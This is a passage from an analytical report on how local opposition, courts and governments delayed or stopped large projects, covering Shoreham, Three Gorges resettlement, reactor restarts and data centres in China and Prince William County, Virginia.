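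In June 1979, ten weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, about 18,000 people marched on the Shoreham plant. Some 500 climbed the fence, and police made 571 arrests. Construction continued, as it had at Seabrook.

Suffolk County cooperated at first, and its executive approved a general radiation emergency plan in August 1978. But in February 1983, after its own hearings, the county legislature voted 15 to 1 that no local plan could protect residents from a serious accident, and ended all planning. Long Island has water on three sides, and its roads are crowded on an ordinary day. Many people living east of Shoreham would have had to drive towards the reactor to escape. Governor Mario Cuomo and the state also refused to take part in emergency planning.

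The county had only declined to help with emergency planning, which the NRC required. It had not ruled that the reactor was unsafe, which federal law would have forbidden. *Shoreham Nuclear Plant* (Roberts, 1986), a memo by a White House lawyer who later became Chief Justice, described the federal government's difficulty. The NRC wanted a plan that had been tested in an exercise, and the county would not take part in one.

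The courts allowed the refusal but limited it. A federal district court upheld the county's right to stay out of evacuation planning (Environmental Law Reporter's *Citizens for an Orderly Energy Policy v. Suffolk, County of* (1985)). The appeals court agreed two years later, since LILCO remained free to apply for its licence (Environmental Law Reporter's *Citizens for an Orderly Energy Policy v. Suffolk, County of* (1987)). However, when the county made it a crime to play the part of county officials in LILCO's own drill, a federal judge struck the law down (Environmental Law Reporter's *Long Island Lighting Co. v. County of Suffolk* (1986)). Suffolk could therefore withhold its own police and buses but could not stop the company from trying to manage without them. LILCO planned to have its employees direct traffic, but a New York judge held that a private company had no such police powers.

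In October 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission dropped its rule that state and local governments had to take part in evacuation planning. For about eight years, the rule had let those governments block a plant by refusing to take part. It had already had most of its effect on Shoreham, because the Long Island Lighting Company had finished the plant in 1983 and was still paying for it.

The reactor had a capacity of 809 megawatts and had cost $5.3 billion, more than 80 times the first estimate. Since 1985 it had run only at low power, for tests. LILCO was close to bankruptcy and could recover the money only through higher electricity rates, which the state controlled. In September 1987 the state's Public Service Commission had refused it an increase. LILCO's customers had little sympathy, partly because a storm in 1985 had left parts of eastern Long Island without power for up to two weeks.

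The state and LILCO announced a tentative deal in May 1988, as the Los Angeles Times' *New York Agrees to Scuttle Never-Used Nuclear Plant* (1988) reported. New York would take the plant for $1 and dismantle it. LILCO could raise its rates by 5 per cent a year for at least three years and perhaps ten. It also expected a large tax write-off. The parties settled final terms in 1989. The NRC granted Shoreham a full operating licence that April, but LILCO did not use it. In June 1990 LILCO and the Long Island Power Authority, a state agency, applied to transfer the plant for decommissioning.

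Richard Kessel, who fought Shoreham as head of the state's consumer protection board, later told the Long Island Press that the plant would have operated commercially without the state's deal. He seems to be right, because the refusal to plan an evacuation only delayed the plant until its owner needed a financial rescue, and the state then used its control over electricity prices to close it.

### Why a half-built plant cannot wait

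Utilities add the cost of financing an unfinished plant to its price. Accountants call this the allowance for funds used during construction, and it compounds like interest.

A hypothetical reactor takes six years to build and costs $300 million a year, paid at the end of each year, with interest at 10 per cent. The concrete, steel and labour come to $1.8 billion, and interest raises the total to $2.31 billion by opening day. If a dispute stopped the project for two years, the added cost would depend almost entirely on when the halt came.

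| When the two-year halt comes | Money tied up by then | Extra interest by opening day |
|---|---|---|
| Before construction, with only land and studies paid for | $20 million | $7 million |
| Halfway through construction | $993 million | $278 million |
| After completion, while waiting for a licence | $2.31 billion | $486 million |

The middle figure comes from two more years of interest on $993 million, which adds 21 per cent, or $209 million, and then interest on that $209 million for the three years it takes to finish the plant. None of this extra money pays for construction. The example leaves out wages for idle staff and the rising price of materials. At the same 10 per cent rate, interest on a finished plant costing $5.3 billion, as Shoreham did, would be about $1.5 million a day.

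Slow construction raises costs just as a halt does. The average construction time for an American reactor doubled from six years to twelve during the 1970s. Spending $1.8 billion evenly over twelve years instead of six raises the total cost, with interest, from $2.31 billion to $3.21 billion.

Regulators usually let a utility recover much of the cost of a cancelled plant from its customers, most often over ten years, a protection that data-centre companies lack. The utility could also deduct the loss from its taxes. The Energy Information Administration estimated that investors bore only about a third of the cost under this arrangement.

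### How much of it was protest

American utilities cancelled 100 reactors between 1972 and 1982, or 45 per cent of all the nuclear capacity they had ordered. The dates don't fit very well with the idea that the protest movement at Seabrook, New Hampshire, caused the cancellations.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Reactors cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
| 1973 | 41 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 7 |
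| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 14 |
| 1979 | 0 | 8 |
| 1980 | 0 | 16 |
| 1981 | 0 | 6 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 |

Reactor orders collapsed in 1975, two years before the Seabrook arrests and four years before Three Mile Island. Utilities made 52 of the cancellations, more than half, before the accident. They had deferred 70 reactors by the end of September 1974, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*.

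Slower growth in demand fits the dates better. Until 1972 regional forecasters expected peak electricity use to grow by about 7 per cent a year, enough to double it in a decade. The 1973 oil embargo raised fuel prices and slowed the economy, and by the early 1980s the forecasts had fallen to between 1.8 and 4.2 per cent. Utilities no longer needed the reactors they had ordered to meet the old forecasts, and they also found them harder to finance. Private utilities raised 30 per cent of their new capital from outside investors in the early 1960s and more than half by 1980, just as interest rates were reaching record levels.

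The Energy Information Administration also collected the reasons for each cancellation, from regulators' written decisions or from the utilities. Lower demand was a reason in 52 cases, trouble raising money in 44, regulatory change and delay in 38, and a cheaper alternative in 18. Most cancellations had more than one reason. The notes mention local citizens, environmentalists or consumer groups for only about four reactors.

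These counts may be skewed, because a utility explaining a loss to its regulator would probably rather blame the economy than its own planning. The agency warned that a stated reason was not necessarily the real one, so it checked each reason against industry-wide data. The data supported demand and finance as reasons. The agency concluded that regulation alone could not justify a cancellation, though it could lengthen construction and raise costs until coal looked cheaper.

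Protest could also have worked through regulation, so the 38 regulatory cases are the hardest to interpret. The Heritage Foundation's *Competitive Nuclear Energy Investment* argues that activists turned policy against nuclear power from the early 1970s and that investors then withdrew because of the regulatory risk. Brookings' *The Political Economy of Nuclear Energy in the United States* attributes the halt to basic economics and points out that construction also paused in many other countries. GAO's 1980 report to Congress, *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays*, lists both causes, along with shortages of materials and skilled workers. Utilities also cancelled 39 coal, oil and gas units in the same period, which weakens the Heritage argument, although nuclear plants took longer and cost more to build, so they were more exposed to all of these pressures.

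A national movement or national rules cannot explain why costs varied so much between plants. Duke Power finished its second McGuire reactor, in North Carolina, for $932 a kilowatt, while Shoreham's cost had reached $5,192 by the mid-1980s. Northern California had protests as intense as Long Island's. Differences in management, such as LILCO's changes of plan, probably account for much of the gap.

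Researchers are still trying to separate the causes. In *Beyond Aggregate Failure Rates*, Aksoy, Böse and colleagues object to energy forecasters who use the 45 per cent figure as a general failure rate for new technology. They compare individual reactors with the economic conditions of the time, because a single percentage doesn't show when the wave of reactor projects began to decline or what the utilities faced.

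On this evidence, protest did not cause the national halt. It had more effect on individual plants that were already in financial trouble, and most of all where an elected body could refuse something the plant needed. The three plants fit this pattern, and Seabrook, which had the most arrests, is still running.

### Reactors for data centres

In 2026 the United States is trying to restart three closed nuclear plants. No commercial reactor is known to have returned to service after its owner began decommissioning it. KSL's *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* reports that the Department of Energy is lending up to $4.4 billion for Palisades in Michigan, Duane Arnold in Iowa and the Crane Clean Energy Center in Pennsylvania. Google has a contract to buy power from Duane Arnold, which its owner hopes to restart by early 2029, and Microsoft has a contract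 to buy power from Crane.

Crane is the hardest test of local opinion because it is the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, renamed. Neighbours fought its restart as far as the Supreme Court in 1983. It returned to service in 1985 and ran until 2019, when its owner closed it for economic reasons. Constellation Energy now expects to spend $1.6 billion to restart the 835-megawatt reactor by mid-2027.

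At a public meeting in July 2026, federal officials had to answer residents' fears about Three Mile Island that went back to 1979 (The Express' *Concern persists as former Three Mile Island nuclear plant progresses* (2026)). The Clamshell Alliance has joined a local group, TMI Alert, and two others in a campaign against the restart, according to *Three Mile Island* (2026) on the anti-nuclear site nuclear-news. This opposition is far smaller than the march of 18,000 people on Shoreham, and it has not held up the approvals. In September the NRC found that the restart would have no significant environmental impact (World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026)). At Palisades, anti-nuclear groups and some neighbours petitioned the NRC for a hearing, but the delay there in 2026 happened because the owner stopped loading fuel after one assembly tilted.

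Plant towns may differ from other towns for several reasons. All three plants closed largely because their electricity was too expensive, not because local movements forced them out. These places lost jobs when the plants closed, and Michigan officials urged Palisades' new owner to reopen it partly for that reason. People unwilling to live near a reactor have had decades to move away or settle elsewhere. A restart also takes no homes and requires no rezoning, and the transmission lines are already there. Crane's neighbours will not have the data centre nearby, because the plant will feed the regional grid. Without surveys of towns with and without a plant, it is only possible to guess which of these reasons matters most. None of them would apply to a new reactor on farmland.

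Crane's opponents also have fewer ways to block the plant than Shoreham's had. Pennsylvania no longer requires a certificate of need for a plant that sells into the competitive market, and under the NRC's 1987 rule a county can't hold up a licence simply by refusing to take part in emergency planning. No county near Crane has tried to do so. All five in the ten-mile zone are taking part, along with the state, and in February 2027 they are due to join a graded exercise of the kind that Suffolk County refused.

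## The Three Gorges Dam and its resettlement

Suffolk County held up a finished reactor by refusing to plan an evacuation, but no county in the path of the Three Gorges reservoir had a comparable power. The central government both promoted and approved the dam, which crosses the Yangtze in Hubei province. Construction officially began in December 1994 and ended in 2009. The reservoir flooded 632 square kilometres, and the government resettled more than a million people.

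In the 1980s, Chinese engineers, economists and members of the national assemblies argued against the dam and helped to postpone the decision for a few years. The valley's residents joined the dispute later, mostly over where they would live and how much compensation they would get, and they never stopped the work.

### How experts helped to postpone the dam

Sun Yat-sen, who led the 1911 revolution, proposed a dam at the Three Gorges in 1919. Its later backers wanted it for flood control, electricity and shipping. After floods on the Yangtze killed an estimated 30,000 people in 1954, Mao Zedong's government took up the idea but then put it off for decades. According to Human Rights Watch's 1995 report *The Three Gorges Dam in China*, uncertainty about the dam led Beijing to freeze almost all investment in the area, which became one of the poorest in the country.

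In 1985 and 1986, a 92-year-old economist, Sun Yueqi, led a group that spent 38 days at the site. The group came from the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, which advises the government but cannot bind it. According to *The Comeback of the Three Gorges Dam (1989-1993)* (Shi and Ji, 1994), the group concluded that the dam would cost three times the official estimate, would not solve the flooding and would not flush enough silt out of its reservoir. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, responded by asking for more study and leaving the dam out of the five-year plan for 1986–1990.

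The water ministry kept preparing for the dam and recruited more than 400 experts to assess the project. Li Rui, a former vice-minister who opposed the dam, said that over 90 per cent of those involved already favoured it. A Canadian engineering consortium also judged the dam feasible.

Both sides then prepared for the spring 1989 meetings of the two assemblies. On 28 February, a publisher in Guizhou province launched *Yangtze! Yangtze!*, a collection of articles against the dam edited by the journalist Dai Qing. In March, 272 congress delegates, about a tenth of the total, signed a petition to postpone the dam until the twenty-first century. Officials left the petition out of the formal list of proposals. On 3 April, Yao Yilin, the vice-premier in charge of reviewing the project, told the press that he saw no way to begin work within five years.

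Human Rights Watch gives the book much of the credit for the postponement, but the book's role was probably smaller, because Yao had said the same thing to the advisory conference's standing committee on 23 January, five weeks before it came out. Few people in mainland China heard about that speech, so the book and the petition may have helped to publicise the promise. The government was also cutting investment to control inflation, which gave it another reason to wait. The experts' clearest success is the 1986 decision, which responded directly to their report.

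### From postponement to approval

On 4 June 1989 the army crushed the pro-democracy protests around Tiananmen Square in Beijing. Police detained Dai Qing in July and held her for ten months. In October the government banned *Yangtze! Yangtze!* and ordered the publisher to destroy the remaining 30,000 copies. Officials treated criticism of the dam as support for the protests, and most critics fell silent. Premier Li Peng, the dam's main advocate, was politically stronger after the crackdown.

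By mid-1990 a few journals were printing the opponents' articles again. That July the State Council, China's cabinet, let them speak at a meeting about the dam, but for only a third of the time. It also set up a new committee to review the project, and the committee approved the dam in August 1991. The Los Angeles Times' *China Will Tame the Yangtze* explained that month that major proposals reached the legislature only after Communist Party leaders had decided to approve them. That winter the dam's supporters took some 3,500 people, including congress members, on tours of the site.

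Some party leaders also had doubts. At a meeting in February 1992, Song Ping questioned the model of how silt would build up, and Qiao Shi worried that the engineers would oversimplify the resettlement. The party's general secretary, Jiang Zemin, urged everyone to end the debate, and the meeting backed the dam.

The congress voted on 3 April. Officials had given each delegate several pounds of literature supporting the dam and a few pamphlets opposing it. Huang Shunxing, a delegate originally from Taiwan, stood up to object and later learned that the organisers had cut off every microphone except the chairman's. Three Gorges Probe's *No matter how we vote, we vote in blindness* (2002) takes its title from another delegate's complaint. Our China Story's *China passed report on construction of Three Gorges Dam* gives the result as 1,767 votes for, 177 against, 664 abstentions and 25 not voting.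 About a third of the delegates had withheld their support, which was unprecedented in an assembly that normally approved whatever the government proposed.

The congress could formally have refused the dam, but the party had already decided to build it. The earlier postponement was not binding either. In April 1989 Yao, the vice-premier, ruled out any start before 1996, but in February 1992 he agreed to go ahead. The dam's critics had only his word to rely on, whereas the defenders of Overton Park could go to court when American officials tried to build a highway through it.

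The need for financing might also have given funders a veto over the dam. After 1989 foreign governments and lenders began to withdraw their qualified support, as opinion turned against very large dams. But the water minister proposed to pay for the dam with revenue from an existing dam downstream, higher electricity prices and state bonds. The project could therefore survive years of spending without income, which had bankrupted Seabrook's owner.

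### What residents could do

Full-scale resettlement began in 1994, and the reservoir started to fill in 2003. Under rules that Sichuan province issued in July 1994, residents "may not procrastinate or refuse to relocate under any excuse". Police could fine people who disrupted the work or detain them for 15 days without trial, and other rules let police send them to a labour camp for three years. Residents could complain about their compensation but had no adequate legal way to challenge it, according to Human Rights Watch.

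In February 1994, protests broke out among about 5,000 people who had left their homes in Yichang County, Hubei, and were spending midwinter in flimsy temporary housing. A local official told a Hong Kong newspaper that none of the families had moved into a permanent home, because construction was slow and money was short.

In May 1992 police in Wanxian, a prefecture in the flood zone, seized a network of 179 people in Kai County, according to a confidential police document that Human Rights Watch obtained for its 1995 report. The police called the network the Democratic Youth Party and accused it of trying to disrupt the dam. The reservoir was due to flood Kai County's orange groves. Human Rights Watch suspected that the "party" was a pressure group of worried residents, because the police mentioned no violence, but it could not establish who the members were or what happened to them. The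 police were also arresting democracy activists in several other cities at the time, so the dam may not have been the only reason for the arrests.

The police expected much more unrest, including sit-ins, demonstrations and armed clashes. They pointed out that small reservoirs that had displaced only a few hundred people were still causing disturbances. These documents are better evidence of what the police feared than of what residents did, and they date from before most families had moved.

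Complaining was still dangerous a decade later. In 2006 an unknown attacker paralysed Fu Xiancai, a Hubei farmer who had criticised the resettlement on German television. Officials concluded that he had injured himself.

Many residents may have accepted the move at first. The Los Angeles Times reported that foreign journalists who visited the area before the vote generally found people willing to go if they could expect a better standard of living. Their answers may not have been frank, since the country had just jailed a prominent critic.

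### Resettlement with development

The government's record gave residents good reason to doubt that their lives would improve. China had moved about 10.2 million people for dams and reservoirs since 1949, and official statistics showed that around 3 million of them still lived in extreme poverty. In 1958 officials hurriedly moved 300,000 people from the site of the Xin'anjiang Dam and reportedly sent more than half of them to swamp or wasteland.

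The government promised "resettlement with development" for Three Gorges. Earlier projects had paid families directly for what they lost, but now the state would give much of the compensation to local governments to invest in farms and factories where the displaced people would live. If the investments worked, incomes would recover and then keep growing. Under regulations issued in 1993, one programme paid for infrastructure and jobs in new enterprises, and another would later spend the dam's revenue on production, schools, health care and subsidies, according to *Following resettled people over time* (2017). The policy was more ambitious than the American relocation rules, which mainly helped families to find another home.

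The policy also left the money with local officials, who decided how much to invest on residents' behalf and how much to hand over. Human Rights Watch warned that corruption would reduce what families received. It cited a newspaper report that more than 100 companies claiming to develop the Three Gorges had been set up in Beijing, some apparently with money meant for resettling peasants. The new land was often poorer. People in Shuidong, a village in Kai County, earned 1,500 yuan a year each, compared with 500 in the village chosen to receive them.

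Estimates of how many people the dam displaced vary widely. The government first said 725,000, based on the 1991 census, but participants in a restricted State Council meeting in 1992 heard a figure of 1.98 million. Some scholars think officials understated the first number to make the dam look cheaper. Later accounts mostly use either 1.13 million or 1.3 million, and rarely explain the difference. The lower figure seems to be the planners' projection, which allowed for population growth before the move, and the higher one seems to be the final count. This fits the timing in Our China Story, which puts the number who had left by 2005 at just over 1.1 million, since people were still moving after that as the water rose.

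### Whether people ended up better off

Researchers interviewed a sample of migrants before and after they moved, and compared them with a control group who did not have to move. They measured the effect of the move by subtracting the change in the control group from the change among the migrants. They found that the migrants had gained better housing than the control group, but that most of the other changes in their social and economic position and their health were for the worse.

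This design is good at separating the effects of the move from everything else happening in China. However, it covers only the short term and assumes that the dam did not affect people who stayed, though a sudden influx of workers and money probably changed their lives.

The geographer Brooke Wilmsen followed families for longer. The first survey asked 521 households in Zigui and Badong, two counties in Hubei, about their lives before they moved and in 2003. Some had moved between farming areas, some from a farm to a town and some between towns. The second survey asked about 2011. In *After the Deluge*, Wilmsen (2016) found that incomes had generally fallen by 2003 and temporary work had replaced permanent jobs, but that the gains by 2011 were substantial.

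| | 2003 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Average income | Lower than before the move in all three groups | Much higher than in 2003 |
| Households short of food | Many more than before the move | Fewer than in 2003, still more than before the move |
| Debt | Most households had borrowed heavily | More households in debt than in 2003, and owing more |
| Average savings | Lower than before the move | Half the level before the move |

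Real incomes in rural Zigui rose by 440 per cent between 2003 and 2011, but they started very low because the reservoir had only just flooded the area. Incomes in nearby Yichang city also more than doubled over the same period, before adjusting for inflation. The resettled households narrowed the gap with city residents but remained poorer.

The survey had no true control group, so it cannot show how these households would have fared without the dam. China's economy was booming, and the dam had brought money to Yichang. The figures for life before the move also rely on people's recollections, many of them given at least five years later.

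The second survey reached only 351 of the original households, or 67 per cent. The researchers found no evidence that the missing households had been poorer or less educated in 2003, but 55 of the 170 had moved away permanently, and nobody knows how they fared. The survey covered only two counties in Hubei, while most of the displaced people lived further upstream, in what is now Chongqing. The researchers avoided more probing methods because they feared the authorities would harass interviewees, and some households may have been careful about what they said.

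Together the two studies suggest several years of hardship followed by a recovery, at least for some. By 2011 rural households with new farmland were doing better than those that had moved to towns. In *Is Land-based Resettlement Still Appropriate for Rural People in China?*, Wilmsen (2018) argues that land let families adapt at their own pace, even as jobs outside farming became more important.

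Some of the recovery may be due to the critics. In 2011 the government admitted that the resettlement had problems and drew up a new support plan. *Following resettled people over time* attributes the high public spending in the area partly to the early studies, most of which had found losses. The criticism could not stop the dam, but it probably helped some of the people the dam displaced. Government support also made households more dependent on pensions and subsidies, so their gains could shrink if the government cut its spending.

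### Projects that China has halted

Other Chinese projects show that people in China can sometimes stop a large project the state wants, although Three Gorges might suggest otherwise.

The Xiaonanhai Dam was a 1,760-megawatt project on the Yangtze upstream of Chongqing. The Chongqing government promoted it under Bo Xilai, a powerful politician who fell from office in 2012. Environmentalists opposed it because it would flood part of a reserve for rare fish. An official study in 2003 had found its economic returns unremarkable, and it would have cost more than three times as much per kilowatt as Three Gorges. In 2011 the State Council shrank the reserve to make room for the dam, and preliminary work started in March 2012. Three years later the Ministry of Environmental Protection ordered the project cancelled.

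The opponents' arguments had changed little since 2011, but by 2015 Bo was in prison and a national ministry was willing to enforce the reserve's protection. It is hard to tell how much the campaign contributed. Without it the ministry might have had less reason to act, but the campaign had failed while Bo was in power.

Protesters had a more direct influence in Xiamen, a prosperous port in Fujian province. In 2007 residents circulated text messages against a planned factory for paraxylene, a chemical used to make polyester. The city suspended the project, and thousands of people marched in June to demand its cancellation. The authorities held public hearings and then moved the project down the coast to Zhangzhou, where the factory opened. Explosions hit the plant in 2013 and 2015.

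Xiamen's residents got the factory moved, which shifted the danger to people in a less prosperous place. The factory could move because it needed land and a port, but not one particular port. The Three Gorges Dam could not go anywhere else, and by 1992 the party's leaders had publicly committed to it. A city government also has more to fear from a crowd outside its offices than Beijing had from farmers scattered along hundreds of kilometres of river.

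An authoritarian state therefore does have veto points over where to build, usually held by ministries, party leaders and nervous city governments. Outsiders can influence these officials only while the officials are free to disagree with each other. Residents usually cannot use a vote or court order to hold officials to a concession.

### China's data centres

China now builds many of its large data centres in its poorer western provinces, under a policy the government named "Eastern Data, Western Computing" in 2021. The west has more land, cooler air and plenty of wind and solar power, and the data centres there serve companies on the crowded east coast.

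Reports of resistance to data centres in China are hard to find. In July 2026, AFP journalists visited the Gui'an New Area in Guizhou, where Huawei has its largest data centre, and the residents they interviewed were positive, according to The Star's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* (2026). A shopkeeper said the site used to be "a barren mountain", and another resident said villagers who once had to leave to find work now had jobs nearby. AFP also noted that China tightly controls dissent, especially over central government policy, so a few positive interviews cannot show that nobody objects.

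Guizhou's economy has grown by an average of 7.4 per cent a year over the past decade, but its wage growth was the second lowest in the country and the province is among the most indebted. *Storing data on the margins* (2022), based on a year of fieldwork around the Tencent, Huawei and Apple sites in Gui'an, argues that the government risks putting the data centres' need for land and power above local people's welfare. All three companies refused interviews. Part of the Tencent site lies on a former prison labour farm, so the state may have needed less land from households there than elsewhere.

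Nothing suggests that data centres have displaced people on anything like the scale of Three Gorges, as one would expect given that a data centre takes up far less land than a reservoir. But people did use the land that data centres now take, and in Inner Mongolia the new sites stand on former grazing land. The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects* reported that the regional government signed projects worth 186 billion yuan, about $27 billion, in a single day in August 2026. One campus in the region is planned to draw more than two gigawatts. The article mentions no local opposition, but it quotes no herders.

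The lack of visible protest could mean that these data centres do little harm, that people expect to gain from them, or that objecting is too risky. Interviews with residents who could speak safely would help distinguish these explanations, but the studies of Three Gorges show how difficult such interviews are to arrange.

Building without opposition has drawbacks even if local consent is set aside. Zhang (2026) argues in *Democracy vs data centers* that China's top-down expansion led to massive overcapacity and cancelled projects, and that opposition in the United States helps prevent similar waste. The claim about China has some support. MERICS's *Oceans of data lift all boats* reports that data centres in Zhongwei, a city in north-western China, were two-thirds idle in 2021. However, China's daily use of AI models, measured in the units of text they process, rose more than a thousandfold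 between early 2024 and March 2026, so capacity that looked wasteful in 2021 may be useful now. The claim about the United States is harder to support, because residents who block a data centre over noise or water are not judging whether the country needs it.

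## The Prince William County data-centre fight in Virginia

The families in the path of the Three Gorges reservoir could not refuse to move. In Prince William County, in the outer suburbs of Washington, some landowners wanted to sell to data-centre developers, and their neighbours objected. The developers' planned campus, the Digital Gateway, would have put as many as 37 data centres on farmland beside Manassas National Battlefield Park, the site of two Civil War battles. The county approved it in December 2023. Courts voided the approval in 2025 and 2026, and the last developer gave up in July 2026.

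### From the landowners' request to the vote

In late 2020, landowners and homeowners along Pageland Lane approached members of the county board about selling to data-centre companies, according to All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026). Their land lay in a narrow corridor between the battlefield park and a state forest, and the county had zoned it for farming.

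The eight elected members of the Board of County Supervisors had to approve the data-centre development twice. In November 2022 the board amended the comprehensive plan, which sets out how the county expects to use its land but doesn't permit anyone to build. Jeanine Lawson, a Republican who voted against the amendment, called it "bold favoritism to big tech and a small group of landowners", according to the Royal Examiner. Two developers, QTS and Compass Datacenters, still needed rezonings. *Board of County Supervisors v. Oak Valley Homeowners Association* (Raphael, 2026), the appeals-court opinion that later decided the case, describes the three they sought.

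| Rezoning | Developer | Acres | Floor area | Height limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compass | Compass Datacenters | 884 | 11.5 million sq ft | 85 feet in most areas |
| Digital Gateway North | QTS | 534 | 7 million sq ft | 83 feet |
| Digital Gateway South | QTS | 342 | 3.7 million sq ft | 60 feet |

The board's chair, Ann Wheeler, supported the project and lost her party's primary in June 2023. The next month Lawson proposed leaving major land-use decisions to the board that would take office in January. The supervisors rejected the proposal on party lines, according to WTOP's *Prince William Co. supervisors kill measure that could have delayed vote* (2023). In November the county's Planning Commission recommended refusing all three rezonings. The planning staff did the same, partly because the developers had not shown exactly where the buildings would go.

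The hearing began on 12 December 2023. Robert Weir, a supervisor who opposed the project, moved to postpone the hearing until the county had given proper public notice, but his motion failed by five votes to three. The board then heard more than 17 hours of public comment. In the early hours the developers handed in revised proffers, which are commitments a developer offers that become part of the zoning. Before the vote, staff told the board that they had not been able to check the changes thoroughly.

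Weir's motion to refuse the rezonings failed on a 4–4 tie. A motion to approve them then passed 4–3 with one abstention, 27 hours after the meeting began. Wheeler cast the deciding vote in her last weeks in office, and one supervisor suggested that the board was hurrying so that she could vote before she left.

### The case for the campus and the case against it

Wheeler's main argument was tax revenue. The county depended heavily on homeowners' property taxes, and in 2019 people there regarded raising 30 per cent of the tax base from businesses as a "moonshot", she told a local magazine, as summarised by All Virginia News. She said data-centre revenue was projected at about $65 million in the county's 2020 budget and about $550 million in its 2027 budget. Supporters expected the Digital Gateway to bring between $5 billion and $20 billion in investment, and QTS also promised thousands of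 jobs.

The budget figures cover revenue from every data centre in the county, and none of it came from the Digital Gateway. They are good evidence that data centres can spare homeowners a large amount of tax. But that revenue grew more than eightfold without the campus, which weakens the argument that the county needed this site.

Landowners could reasonably complain that the county's zoning stopped them from selling to a willing buyer for more than farmland would fetch. Their neighbours had relied on the same zoning when they bought. Jeffrey Jensen, who keeps 25 beehives next to the site, testified that he and his wife moved there in 2008 to retire in "a protected rural area". He and other neighbours expected their homes to lose value, and the appeals court found this plausible.

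Supporters also pointed out that high-voltage power lines already crossed the area. But the Piedmont Environmental Council, a conservation group that opposed the campus, estimated that it would have needed 3 to 6 gigawatts, roughly the demand of several million households. The group counted 14 substations and several new 500-kilovolt lines in the project plans. Even if its estimate is too high, the existing lines would probably have supplied only a small part of the power.

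Water use was less of an issue than it is elsewhere. Wheeler said that air would cool the buildings, so they would use little water. The neighbours were more concerned that runoff from construction and paving would harm their drinking wells.

The opponents gained national allies because of the battlefield. The American Battlefield Trust, a preservation group, said part of the campus would stand on land that the National Park Service defines as core battlefield.

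Neighbours mostly talked about noise. One resident feared for her autistic son, who is very sensitive to sound, and another for his polo horses. Michael Donegan, who had run data centres for the Army, testified that backup generators were "extremely noisy". The developers promised to limit noise at the edge of residential land to 60 decibels by day and 55 at night. In their presentation to the board, they listed woodland at about 15 decibels and conversation at about 60. The limits did not apply to construction, which one neighbour expected to last 10 to 15 years, or to emergency generators during power cuts.

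The county was also poorly placed to judge those promises. Its staff lacked the expertise to review the noise limits and would have needed to hire a consultant. The developers had studied how the buildings would look from the battlefield, but nobody had studied noise or views for the closest neighbourhoods. Weir apologised to residents for this at the hearing. The tax argument was serious, but the board approved the campus without knowing how much it would harm the people next to it.

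### A missed newspaper advertisement

Residents of Oak Valley, a neighbourhood near the site, had already sued over the 2022 plan amendment and lost. They argued that the supervisors had a legal duty to listen to and consider public comments. The Virginia Court of Appeals rejected this argument in 2025, and the state Supreme Court declined to hear the case. But the appeals court accepted that people who lived within 2,000 feet and described specific harms had standing to sue.

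After the December 2023 vote, two groups of landowners sued within the 30 days that state law allows for complaints about public notice. They won with an argument about newspaper advertisements.

Virginia required a county to advertise a rezoning hearing at least twice in a local newspaper, at least six days apart, with the first notice no more than 14 days before the vote. The notice had to include the text of the proposed ordinance or name a place where people could read it. Prince William's own ordinance also required the hearing to take place at least five days after the second notice, a rule the state had dropped in 2023 but the county had not yet removed.

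The board's clerk planned notices in *The Washington Post* for 28 November and 5 December, which would have met every requirement. When the clerk emailed the request on 20 November, the newspaper replied that it needed confirmation by 3 p.m. the next day. The clerk did not confirm, so the first notice never ran. The county kept the hearing date and ran three notices in December instead.

| Notice | Why it was defective |
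|---|---|
| 2 December | The public could not read the draft ordinances until 7 December |
| 5 December | The drafts were still unavailable, and only three days had passed since the previous notice |
| 9 December | It ran three days before the hearing instead of five, and a single valid notice would not have been enough |

A woman took the advertisement to the clerk's office on 4 December and asked to see the documents it mentioned. Staff told her the documents would not be available until the 7th.

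### Two judges and an appeal

The two lawsuits went to different judges, who disagreed. State law protects a county that submits a correct and timely notice if the newspaper then fails to print it. In October 2024 Judge Tracy Hudson ruled that this protected Prince William and dismissed one of the suits. Judge Kimberly Irving, who had the other, thought she could not tell from the documents alone who was to blame. After a five-day trial in June 2025, she found the clerk at fault, and in August she ruled all three rezonings void.

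The county and the developers appealed, arguing that residents who knew about the hearing could not complain about how the county had advertised it. This is a reasonable practical objection, since 17 hours of comment suggests that people had heard about the hearing. Irving had accepted this argument, and ruled against the county only because three of the plaintiffs had not known about the hearing.

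On 31 March 2026 the Court of Appeals unanimously upheld Irving's decision, but for a broader reason. It held that knowing about a hearing excuses only a county's failure to send the required letters to nearby landowners. The advertisements protect the whole public, so anyone with standing can enforce the advertising rules. Raphael acknowledged that missing a deadline by a day could waste months of planning, but wrote that the legislature had chosen a strict rule and the court had to apply it.

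The broader reason mattered for the southern part of the campus. The court also ruled that living near one rezoning did not entitle a resident to challenge the others. The only plaintiff with standing near the southern rezoning was Stephanie Chartrand, who lived 986 feet away and had spoken at the hearing. If the court had accepted the county's argument, those 342 acres would probably have kept their zoning.

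The law firm Williams Mullen warned in *Digital Gateway in Jeopardy* (2026) that courts could overturn even large, high-profile approvals over such mistakes. But like the Supreme Court's Overton Park decision, the ruling did not forbid the project, and the board could have advertised a new hearing and voted again.

### Why there was no second vote

The county dropped out of the case in April 2026, after residents and conservation groups pressed it to. Compass also dropped out and abandoned its part of the campus. QTS appealed to the Virginia Supreme Court alone. On 2 July, QTS withdrew the appeal and said it had decided "after careful consideration" to end the project (Potomac Local News, *QTS Withdraws Supreme Court Appeal, Ending Proposed Digital Gateway Data Center Project*, 2026).

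That ended the litigation. As of December 2026 the rezonings are void, but the 2022 plan amendment remains in force. Building data centres there would require a new rezoning, with a properly advertised hearing and another vote.

Betsy Merritt, a lawyer at the National Trust for Historic Preservation, told the magazine that public opposition and the supervisors' respect for it had ultimately stopped the project. She said voters had removed the members who supported it, and that the new board would not have approved it again. Her account is only partly right, because Victor Angry, who proposed the motion to approve the rezonings in 2023, was still on the board in June 2026, and the new board defended the rezonings in court for more than two years. That defence had cost taxpayers more than $1.6 million by early 2026, according to the American Battlefield Trust.

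Without the missed advertisement, the approval would probably have survived the change of board. Once the courts struck down the approval, the developers needed a board majority they no longer had.

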